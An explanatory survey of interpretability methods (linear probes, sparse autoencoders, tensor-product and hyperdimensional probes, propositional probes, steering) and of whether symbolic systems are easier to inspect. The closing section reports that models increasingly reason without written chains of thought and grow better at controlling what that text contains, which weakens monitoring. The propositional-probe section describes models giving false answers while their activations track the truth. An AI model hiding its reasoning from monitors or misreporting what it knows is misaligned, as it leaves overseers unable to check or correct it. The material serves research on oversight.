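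The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" became common only recently, with two new papers using it in 2022 and 447 in 2025, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). Some researchers use it to mean that networks represent every feature as a direction (the strong version), and others to mean only that networks represent some features this way (the weak version).

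The strong version has known exceptions. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday, so no single direction can put the days in order. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but adds that directions approximate some features well.

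The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because failing to find one feature is not evidence about other features or other models. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim is testable only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data. Changing only the definition of the feature can change the result. In a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time. When researchers trained the probes to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%.

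A network can also store features as directions that a linear readout cannot recover. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. For example, when two features are stored in a single number as f₁ − f₂, a ReLU recovers them almost perfectly, but the best linear decoder does not.

### Finding information and showing that the network uses it

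A linear probe tests for a fact by computing w · h + c from an activation vector h. A positive result indicates that the fact is present. One simple way to choose w is to average the vectors for texts with the fact and subtract the average for texts without it.

A successful probe shows that h carries information about the fact, but the network may not use that information. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) recommends combining probes with interventions. In the Othello network, researchers used probes to find the pattern for a black piece on square e4 and changed it to the pattern for a white one. The network then chose moves that suited a white piece, so the pattern affected its play.

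Activation patching is an intervention that needs no probe. Researchers run a model on two texts, copy the vector at one token and layer from the first run into the second, and see whether the second answer changes to match the first. This locates information that affects the answer, but it doesn't show how the vector encodes that information.

### Letting a network list the features

A probe finds only what researchers thought to look for, and they need to know the right answers to train it. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of features. Given an activation vector x, it computes an activation for each feature and then rebuilds x from one direction dᵢ per feature:

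aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b₀ + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Training minimises the error in the copy plus a penalty on activity:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁‖d₁‖ + a₂‖d₂‖ + … + aₙ‖dₙ‖)

The penalty keeps most features at zero for any one input. Someone still has to work out what each feature means, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. They checked that the bridge was reliably present in the input when the feature was active, and that changing the feature changed the model's behaviour. When they amplified it, Claude kept bringing up the bridge. The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder that found it had trained only on text. Chalmers notes, however, that only just over half of London's boroughs had a feature of their own, and that a "sycophancy" feature may mark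 sycophantic behaviour without being a concept of sycophancy.

More recent tests raise doubts about how many of these features belong to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. On real activations, they compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 for causal editing, against 0.72.

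*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two further problems. Retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start reproduced only about 30% of its features. Probes built on autoencoder features also did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passed a demanding test, but that is weak evidence for the millions of other features.

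### Why a list of concepts isn't enough

Suppose a perfect autoencoder shows that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model. Chalmers points out that the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Adding "not" to the list of active concepts wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the list doesn't show what "not" applies to.

Zhang and McCoy trace this to the usual form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which an activation vector is a sum of concept vectors:

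h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

A sum of concept vectors has been called a "bag of concepts". *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) observes that such sums suit unordered sets, and that anything more structured needs another way to combine vectors. A separate feature for each pair of concept and role, such as "cats as subject", would record which concept fills which role, but it would again require one unit per pair.

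Treating features as an unordered bag also causes problems in practice with ordinary text. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) changed the meaning of texts in controlled ways and found that changes in the set of active autoencoder features did not correspond to the changes in meaning.

### Four methods from one equation

Zhang and McCoy proposed in August 2026 that tensor products could supply the missing structure and explain why several interpretability methods work. They fitted the same kind of equation as DISCOVER, in which a matrix W and a vector b turn a tensor product representation into an activation vector. They then used each fitted equation to build analogies, probes, autoencoder features and activation patches.

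The test sentences all had the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and five verbs. Three of the models were embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector, typically for search. The other three were language models, for which the vector of the period represented the sentence. The experiments also included small recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of six numbers.

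| Model | Type | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language | 0.64 |

They suggest that language models score lower because nobody trained the period's vector to summarise the sentence.

**Analogies.** If the equation holds, replacing "doctor" with "lawyer" as the subject always adds the same vector:

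W((lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject)

Everything else in the two sentences cancels out. In ModernBERT, the actual differences for a given replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 across sentences, and the differences computed from the equation had a similarity of 0.94 to the actual ones. Analogies built from the equation did at least as well as ordinary ones and needed one run of the model instead of three.

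**Probes.** The equation also explains why a linear probe can read out the subject of a sentence. Write the tensor product's grid as one long list t, so that h = Wt + b. Recovering the subject takes three steps:

1. Undo the matrix with an approximate inverse, W⁺, which gives t ≈ W⁺(h − b).
2. Unbind the subject by multiplying the grid by u, the dual vector of the subject role.
3. Take the dot product of the result with the vector f for each candidate word.

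Together, these steps give each word the score

(f ⊗ u) · W⁺(h − b)

This only multiplies the entries of h by fixed numbers and adds them up, so it is a linear probe of the form w · h + c that does not need to be trained as a classifier.

For example, in the toy sentences from the account of tensor products, cats is (1, 0), dogs is (0, 1), subject is (1, 1) and object is (1, −1), so the subject's dual vector is (½, ½). Suppose that W leaves the grid unchanged and b is zero. Then "cats chase dogs" gives h = (1, 1, 1, −1). The weights for cats as the subject are (½, ½, 0, 0), which give a score of 1, and those for dogs are (0, 0, ½, ½), which give 0. For "dogs chase cats", h is (1, −1, 1, 1), and the scores are 0 for cats and 1 for dogs.

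In EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the constructed probes identified subjects, verbs and objects with at least 98% accuracy, close to that of trained probes. They were less accurate in ModernBERT, at 90% for subjects compared with 99% for a trained probe. The constructed subject and object probes share one set of word vectors, a connection researchers wouldn't see if they trained each probe separately.

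Undoing W is the weakest step. The grid often has far more numbers than the activation vector, so W has no exact inverse. Zhang and McCoy had to tune the approximation carefully, and they say they can't explain in principle why it works as well as it does.

The recurrent networks also show that a probe can miss information that a network contains. One network reversed lists perfectly, but a trained linear probe identified the first number only 59% of the time, and the constructed probe was about as inaccurate. The decoder still reversed almost every list correctly when it received the equation's vectors instead of the real ones.

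**Autoencoder features.** A probe for each word-role pair, followed by a ReLU, forms the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. Autoencoders constructed this way explained 92–99% of the variance in the activation vectors. Zhang and McCoy then compared feature activity on sentences with and without each concept. The constructed features were more active on the sentence with the concept in 95–100% of comparisons, against 73–98% for features from ordinary autoencoders. The ordinary autoencoders had a harder task because they had to learn the features that the constructed ones were given in advance.

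**Activation patching.** In the last test, a language model had to complete the second sentence here:

the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the ___

Ordinary patching runs the model on the same text with "linguist" in place of "actor" and copies a vector from that run. The constructed version skips that run and adds W((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject) to the existing vector. Zhang and McCoy compared the effects of the two methods at every layer and token position, and found a correlation above 0.999 in all three language models.

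### What the unification establishes

The match with patching shows that the equation captures differences that affect a model's answer, even though it leaves much of the variance in the period vectors unexplained. But, as with DISCOVER, a good fit doesn't show that the model binds words to roles systematically. If the model used an unrelated vector for each word-role pair, such as "linguist as subject", the differences would still cancel, and each pair could still have its own probe, feature and patch.

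Zhang and McCoy therefore also fitted new equations without certain pairs, such as "professor" as a subject. On sentences containing those pairs, R² averaged 0.95, compared with 0.97 on other new sentences. They ran this test on the embedding models and recurrent networks, but not the language models.

The fixed template also makes the task much easier than reading ordinary text. Zhang and McCoy knew which concepts each sentence contained and chose the roles themselves. They designed the task this way to study how a network encodes concepts without also having to identify the concepts. A monitoring tool would have to work out both which concepts are present and how the network encodes them.

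### The Hyperdimensional Probe

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, use hypervectors as an intermediate language between a model and the person studying it. They tested it on analogies such as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to", where the answer is "peso". The method has four steps:

1. Give each of 2,996 concepts a random hypervector with 4,096 entries of +1 or −1. These form the codebook.
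2. Run the language model on the analogy without its last word. Take the final token's vectors from the second half of the layers, sort them into five clusters, and add up the cluster averages.
3. Train a neural network, the encoder, to turn the result into the hypervector for denmark ⊙ krone + mexico ⊙ peso, keeping only the sign of each entry.
4. Multiply the encoder's output by "mexico" and look for similar vectors in the codebook. If the probe works, it finds "peso".

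The encoder trained on analogies written with punctuation, as in "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso", and the test used the wordier form. The roughly 114,000 analogies covered facts, grammar, word meanings and arithmetic. The six language models ranged from GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, to Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion.

The table shows how often each method found the right concept. The logit lens applies a model's output layer to vectors from earlier layers to see which words already score highest at those layers.

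| Method | GPT-2 medium | Llama 4 Scout | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own next token | 27% | 8% | 35% |
| Logit lens | 30% | 77% | 54% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top 10 features | 6% | 60% | 46% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top 100 features | 40% | 92% | 82% |
| Hyperdimensional Probe | 69% | 87% | 83% |

Llama 4's figure of 8% mostly reflects formatting, because its most likely next token was usually a space. The probe did worst on arithmetic. For analogies such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", it found no concept about 90% of the time in the two models for which Bronzini and colleagues broke down the results by subject.

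Bronzini and colleagues also used a version of the probe on questions about short passages. When Llama 3.1 8B answered wrongly, the concepts found after its answer were 8.0% less related to the question than those found before it, compared with 4.8% less over all questions. They suggest that the model had lost focus on the question. However, the link between this drop and wrong answers was weak, and they didn't test whether restoring the lost concepts would improve the answers.

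### The model or the codebook?

For the analogies, Bronzini and colleagues trained the encoder to produce bound pairs, so the bound-pair structure in its output comes from the codebook and the training targets. Finding mexico ⊙ peso there doesn't show that the language model binds the two concepts by multiplication, or even that it binds them at all.

It's also uncertain whether "peso" comes from the language model or the encoder. The encoder has 55 to 71 million parameters and was tested on the same word pairs it was trained on. It could have learned to produce mexico ⊙ peso from a vector with traces of "Mexico" and "currency", even if the language model hadn't yet worked out the answer. Bronzini and colleagues took the change of wording between training and test as a safeguard against this, but the encoder could still rely on pairs it had learned in training.

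The control tests show that the probe's answers depend on the language model's activations, since it found the right concept only 8% of the time when the activations were shuffled. But the answers would depend on the activations just as much if the encoder recognised the question from them and supplied the answer itself. A stronger test would exclude the pair "Mexico" and "peso" from training but include each of them in other pairs. Training the probe on a language model with random weights would also help, since any success would have to come from the encoder.

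The procedure may also have raised the score slightly, because the researchers chose which concept to unbind with by comparing the results with the right answer as well as with the words in the text. In about 80% of cases, though, they chose the obvious concept, such as "Mexico".

These problems affect Zhang and McCoy's equation less because it predicts the network's vectors from the concepts, and the researchers could then test those predicted vectors inside the network. The main version of the Hyperdimensional Probe only infers concepts from the network's vectors, so it can't test whether the network uses those concepts.

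### Reading out whole statements

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) read complete statements, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy), from a model's activations. They studied Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, as it processed texts about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food.

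Feng and colleagues used linear probes to detect names, countries, jobs and foods at each token. They then used binding IDs, labels that Feng and Steinhardt had found in 2023, to decide which country belonged to which person. To find the part of the activation space that holds these labels, they removed the difference between two people's labels, which reduced the model's answers about who lived where to chance. Then they searched for small changes to a name's vector and a country's vector that together made the right answer more likely again.

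The search found a subspace of 50 dimensions out of 5,120. Swapping two people's vectors within it switched the countries the model assigned to them, so the model uses this information. The probe compares each country, job and food with the names inside this subspace and assigns it to the most similar name.

The researchers also asked the model about each person, to compare its answers with the probe's. Each score below is the number of true statements reported, divided by the number of statements that are true, reported, or both, so a perfect score is 1.

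| Text | Model's answers | Propositional probe |
|---|---|---|
| Simple templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, with "Always answer the opposite" added | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, with the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

Although the probes were trained only on the templates, they worked fairly well on stories and on another language. But they recovered all six statements in only 55% of the English stories.

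In the last three rows, the model gave wrong answers, but its activations still held a mostly accurate account of the text. This is perhaps to be expected, because a model that has to answer "the opposite" needs to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. Someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell whether the model had misread the text or misreported it, but the probe provides evidence of which it was.

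A probe of this kind can't correct errors in how the model represents the text. In another test, the text made clear the gender of a person in a stereotypically male or female job, such as chief executive or nurse. Both the model's answers and the probe were more accurate when the gender matched the stereotype, but the probe was much less biased. Feng and colleagues conclude that the bias affects how the model binds gender to a person as well as how it answers.

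The probe also assigns the relation in each statement based only on the type of word, so it outputs any country bound to Carol as the place where she lives. It would presumably output that Carol lives in Italy even if the text were about her leaving Italy. With three people in the text, the similarity scores no longer clearly separated the second person from the third.

Chalmers regards the method as a promising step from concepts to propositions, but points out that identifying a proposition isn't enough either, because a model might represent an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about. Probes of this kind detect what a model represents as true. It isn't obvious how to train one to detect goals, because researchers would first need an independent way to know what the model's goals are.

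## Whether symbols or hypervectors make a system easier to inspect and control

To read "Carol lives in Italy" out of a language model, researchers needed several probes and a search through thousands of dimensions. A symbolic program would simply have stored LivesIn(Carol, Italy). This is why many people expect symbols, or hypervectors that stand for symbols, to make a system easier to inspect and control. The argument has five premises:

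1. The system's internal tokens have names that people can read.
2. A token's name correctly describes what the token does.
3. The whole system is small enough for people to follow.
4. Editing a token has the effect that its name suggests.
5. All of this stays true when the system is as capable as today's learned ones.

A symbolic program easily satisfies the first premise because programmers choose the names of its symbols. A hypervector has a name as long as someone keeps the codebook, but researchers have to name the directions in a trained network themselves. The other premises are less certain.

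### Misleading names

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to giving parts of a program names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He wrote that a researcher who gives a program's main loop such a name is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent (quoted in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). He advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding.

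McDermott's objection applies to any symbol, because rules work on form alone. If every token had a new name, the program that concluded that chimpanzees are mammals would start from:

(G1 G4 G2)
(G2 G4 G3)

Someone who studies the program can work out that G4 is a transitive relation, but not whether it means "is a", "is taller than" or "is north of". The original names showed the reader what the programmer had in mind, but they didn't settle the meaning inside the program either. To show that G2 means "ape", the programmer would need evidence of a connection to apes, such as the program using G2 to sort photographs of them.

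Some names are easier to check than others. Anyone can run an operation called "rotate" and see whether it turns a grid by 90 degrees. There is no such quick check for "GOAL" or "HARMFUL", the names that matter most for controlling the system.

Features in trained networks have the same problem. Researchers usually label a feature after seeing what activates it, which is better than naming it in advance but doesn't show that the network uses the feature. On the six-level scale that Shi and colleagues use to grade claims about features, a claim near the top requires an intervention. The claim that a token called "GOAL" represents a goal should require one too.

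### How much a person can follow

People can understand every rule in a program without understanding the program as a whole. XCON, a rule-based program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computer orders, had about 6,200 rules by 1987. Elliot Soloway and colleagues reported that year that about half the rules changed each year and that XCON was becoming harder to change.

One reason is that a rule can be easy to read and still affect other rules that it doesn't refer to. Suppose one rule adds a small disk drive to any order without a drive, and another puts orders with a small drive in a small cabinet. If a maintainer changes the first rule to add a large drive instead, the second no longer applies to those orders, and some end up with no cabinet.

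*Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (Cherniak, 1988) estimates that a program for a whole human mind would have roughly 3 million elements: about 2.3 million words, concepts, facts, goals and personal memories, plus 600,000 categories for perception and movement. Reading them at one minute each would take a person about 25 working years, and about 4.5 trillion pairs of them might interact. Cherniak expects such a program to be heavily interconnected, to use shortcuts that are formally incorrect, and to have no elegant overall design. He concludes that nobody could reasonably establish that it was the right program.

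To show how quickly checking becomes impossible, he imagines a computer that looks for contradictions by trying every combination of true and false. Even if it checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton, checking 138 independent propositions would take longer than the history of the universe. Modern solvers skip most combinations and routinely handle far larger problems, so the example is weaker than it looks, but his point about interconnection doesn't depend on it.

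Cherniak's estimate is rough, and a useful system needn't copy a human mind. If its knowledge rested on a few general principles, as in the ideal Queloz describes, people would have much less to read. But large collections of everyday knowledge have so far needed very many separate entries. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat estimated that encoding the common sense behind a desk encyclopedia would take about 300 programmer-years of work over a decade. His project, Cyc, was still running three decades later.

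The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token, so size is not a reason to prefer neural networks. A symbolic program is also easier to inspect because it can list the facts and rules behind each conclusion. For example, concluding that chimpanzees are mammals takes two facts and one rule, even if memory holds millions of others. The list is less useful when the program fails to reach a conclusion, since the cause could be a missing fact or a faulty rule anywhere in the program.

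### Editing a symbol or a hypervector

Editing a symbolic program's memory changes only the chosen expression, so conclusions already drawn from the old version may remain. Suppose a program has concluded from LivesIn(Carol, Italy) that Carol lives in Europe. If someone changes Italy to Peru, the conclusion about Europe stays in memory unless the program recorded where that conclusion came from.

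Hypervectors allow equally precise edits as long as the record is a plain sum. Suppose Mexico replaced the peso with the dollar. In Kanerva's record for Mexico, which adds three role-filler pairs, the edit is:

MX′ = MX − money ⊙ peso + money ⊙ dollar

The result is identical, entry by entry, to a record built from scratch with the dollar in it. The pairs for the country's name and capital don't change.

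The edit is approximate if the system has thresholded the record, keeping just the sign of each entry. If the system applies the same edit and thresholds again, about one entry in eight differs from the corresponding entry in a correctly rebuilt record. The table gives the record's cosine with each pair before and after the edit.

| Pair | Plain sum, before | Plain sum, after | Thresholded, before | Thresholded, after |
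|---|---|---|---|---|
| money ⊙ peso | 0.58 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| money ⊙ dollar | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Each of the other two | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The edit overshoots because it subtracts the peso pair at full strength, while the thresholded record holds that pair at only half strength. The edit also overwrites part of everything else in the record. Each further edit halves the record's similarity to the unedited pairs. After six edits, that similarity is about 0.008, which is less than the typical similarity of 0.01 between unrelated vectors with 10,000 entries. To avoid this, a designer can store the plain sum, edit that, and threshold only a copy, but the plain sum takes more memory.

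The editor also has to know what the record contained. Subtracting money ⊙ yen by mistake would leave the peso pair in place, and a query for Mexico's currency would return the peso and the dollar at equal strength. McCoy and colleagues made edits of the same form in GPT-OSS, using vectors they had fitted to the model, and about 90% succeeded.

The same arithmetic can remove a training example from a hypervector classifier. If each class vector is a plain sum of its examples' vectors, subtracting the example's vector leaves exactly the classifier that would have resulted without it. This stops working after retraining, because the example may have changed which other examples the classifier got wrong, and subtracting its vector doesn't undo the resulting corrections.

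### Who holds the codebook

A hypervector is readable only to someone who has the codebook. When the codebook vectors are random, a record of three role-filler pairs looks statistically the same whatever the fillers are, so nobody can identify them from that vector alone. Comparing records reveals a little more. For example, two countries' records are more similar if the countries share a currency, but the similarity doesn't show which currency it is.

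Kleyko and colleagues describe how wireless sensors can send their readings as sums of bound role-value pairs. The receiver has the hypervectors for the individual roles and values, so it can decode the sum even when the channel is very noisy.

The names become less trustworthy when a trained network supplies the vectors. In the solver for Raven's matrices, the network learns to produce vectors close to the entries in a codebook that people wrote. Clean-up then gives each vector the name of its nearest entry, even if that entry is a poor match. If the codebook lists only red, green and blue and the picture contains an orange shape, clean-up may return "red" with no sign of a problem. Requiring a minimum similarity would catch some of these errors, provided that the network gives unfamiliar colours vectors unlike any in the codebook.

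If training also changes the codebook vectors, they may start to overlap, and unbinding then returns a mixture. Without a codebook, researchers have to find the concepts with probes and then guess their labels, as they would in any other network.

A codebook can also reveal more than a system's owner intended. Suppose an encoder multiplies the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 1, by a random vector for that pixel's position, and adds up the results:

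x = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ

Anyone with the position vectors can take the dot product of x with p₁ and divide by the number of entries, which gives v₁ plus noise. For a handwritten digit with about 100 white pixels and vectors of 10,000 entries, the noise is typically about 0.1, so the digit is easy to recognise.

The same method can recover training data. Decoding a class vector that is a plain sum of its examples normally gives only a blurred average of them. But someone who has copies of the vector from before and after the system learned one more example can subtract one from the other to get that example's vector, then decode it. Behnam Khaleghi and colleagues described this weakness in 2020 and proposed defending against it by lowering the precision of the vectors, dropping some entries and adding noise. These changes protect privacy by making the vectors harder to decode, which also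 makes the system harder to inspect.

### Steering a trained network

The usual way to edit a trained network's behaviour through its vectors is steering. Researchers compute a vector v in the same way as the weights of a simple probe, from texts that show some behaviour and texts that don't. While the model runs, they add a multiple of v to its activations:

h′ = h + αv

This resembles the edit to Mexico's record, except that nobody knows exactly what v contains. It may include anything else that differed between the two sets of texts.

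In 2025, Joschka Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to compute v. All seven moved the model in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied greatly between inputs and often went the wrong way. For example, if the effects followed a bell curve whose standard deviation was twice the mean, about 31% of inputs would move in the wrong direction despite the positive average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, from 2026, found that steering is more reliable when the differences between training activations point in similar directions. Researchers can measure this similarity before they use a vector, so they can tell which behaviours are likely to be hard to steer.

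AxBench, a 2025 benchmark from Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared steering to simpler methods of controlling two Gemma 2 models. The task was to work a given concept into the model's answers without making the answers worse. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. But a prompt doesn't show what happens inside the model, and the model may not follow it.

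### How far a readable program gets

AlexNot, a 2026 program by Nicky Case and Nora Danger, shows what a system can do when all its reasoning is readable. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) applies it to the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. AlexNot contains no neural network. It repeatedly varies the best programs it has found, searching for a short one that reproduces a puzzle's examples. Hand-written pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement and counting guide the search.

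AlexNot scores 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks, at about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger compare this with the top three entries in the 2025 contest, which scored 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6% at $0.20 per task, according to the ARC Prize results. The contest scores come from a different, private set of tasks, so the comparison is approximate.

The leading scores are now much higher. On 4 December 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private tasks (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

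| System | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Joffe and Eliasmith's hypervector solver | Public evaluation | 0.0% |
| AlexNot | Public evaluation | 13.33% |
| NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025 | Private evaluation | 24.0% |
| AlexNot combined with NVARC | Contest leaderboard | 31.53% |
| Yi-Chia Chen's system, the winner in 2026 | Private evaluation | 91.25% |

A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard, so using a small machine doesn't fully explain AlexNot's low score. Symbolic methods were no better at handling the harder version of the test. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches and found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for program search, hybrid and neural methods alike.

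AlexNot's rules are readable, so people can check a rule before they rely on it. Suppose in every example the output keeps one shape, which is both the largest shape and the only red one. "Keep the largest" and "keep the red one" fit the examples equally well but give different answers on a new grid where the largest shape is blue. A person can see which rule AlexNot chose. AlexNot also returns a weighted set of answers, so its output can show the disagreement between the two rules.

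ARC-AGI is a favourable test of readable names because its rules involve colours, shapes and movements that anyone can check on a grid. Case and Danger also used a version of AlexNot to rediscover differential equations from noisy measurements. Equations are just as easy to check, and neither test needs a concept like "harmful", which is harder to check.

Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and they cite the combined score of 31.53% as evidence for hybrids. People can read the program a hybrid finally uses, but they may not be able to tell how its neural part came to propose it.

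### Written reasoning as a symbolic trace

The most capable language models usually write out their reasoning on hard problems before they answer. This record, called a chain of thought, is symbolic. Its words have public meanings and its steps come in order, so a person or another model can check it for signs of trouble. It seems to combine the ease of inspection expected of symbols with the capability of the best learned systems.

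However, the text may not describe the computation that produced the answer. A sentence such as "I will now check the result" can mislead in the same way as a loop called "UNDERSTAND". In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' answers depended on their written reasoning by inserting mistakes into it and cutting it short. The answers depended heavily on the text in some tasks and very little in others.

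Models also have less and less need to write their reasoning down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites the institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

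Those minutes measure how hard a problem is for people, not how many hidden steps a model takes, and the result may not carry over to other kinds of thinking. Still, if a model can do that much without writing, a monitor can't assume the model has no plan just because none appears in the text. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some of the properties are weakening faster than its researchers expected.

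OpenAI's research suggests that the trend will continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but Wang and colleagues conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

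Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is a senior author of that study. He also co-wrote a 2025 paper that asked developers to report on how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. When safety researchers said in September 2026 that Astra reasons less in visible text, Constantin (2026) pointed out the connection in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

Longer tasks may still depend on a stored record. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, with the standard software and 100% with software that carries its reasoning state from one move to the next. But a stored record helps with oversight only if it is in a readable form and the developer lets people read it.
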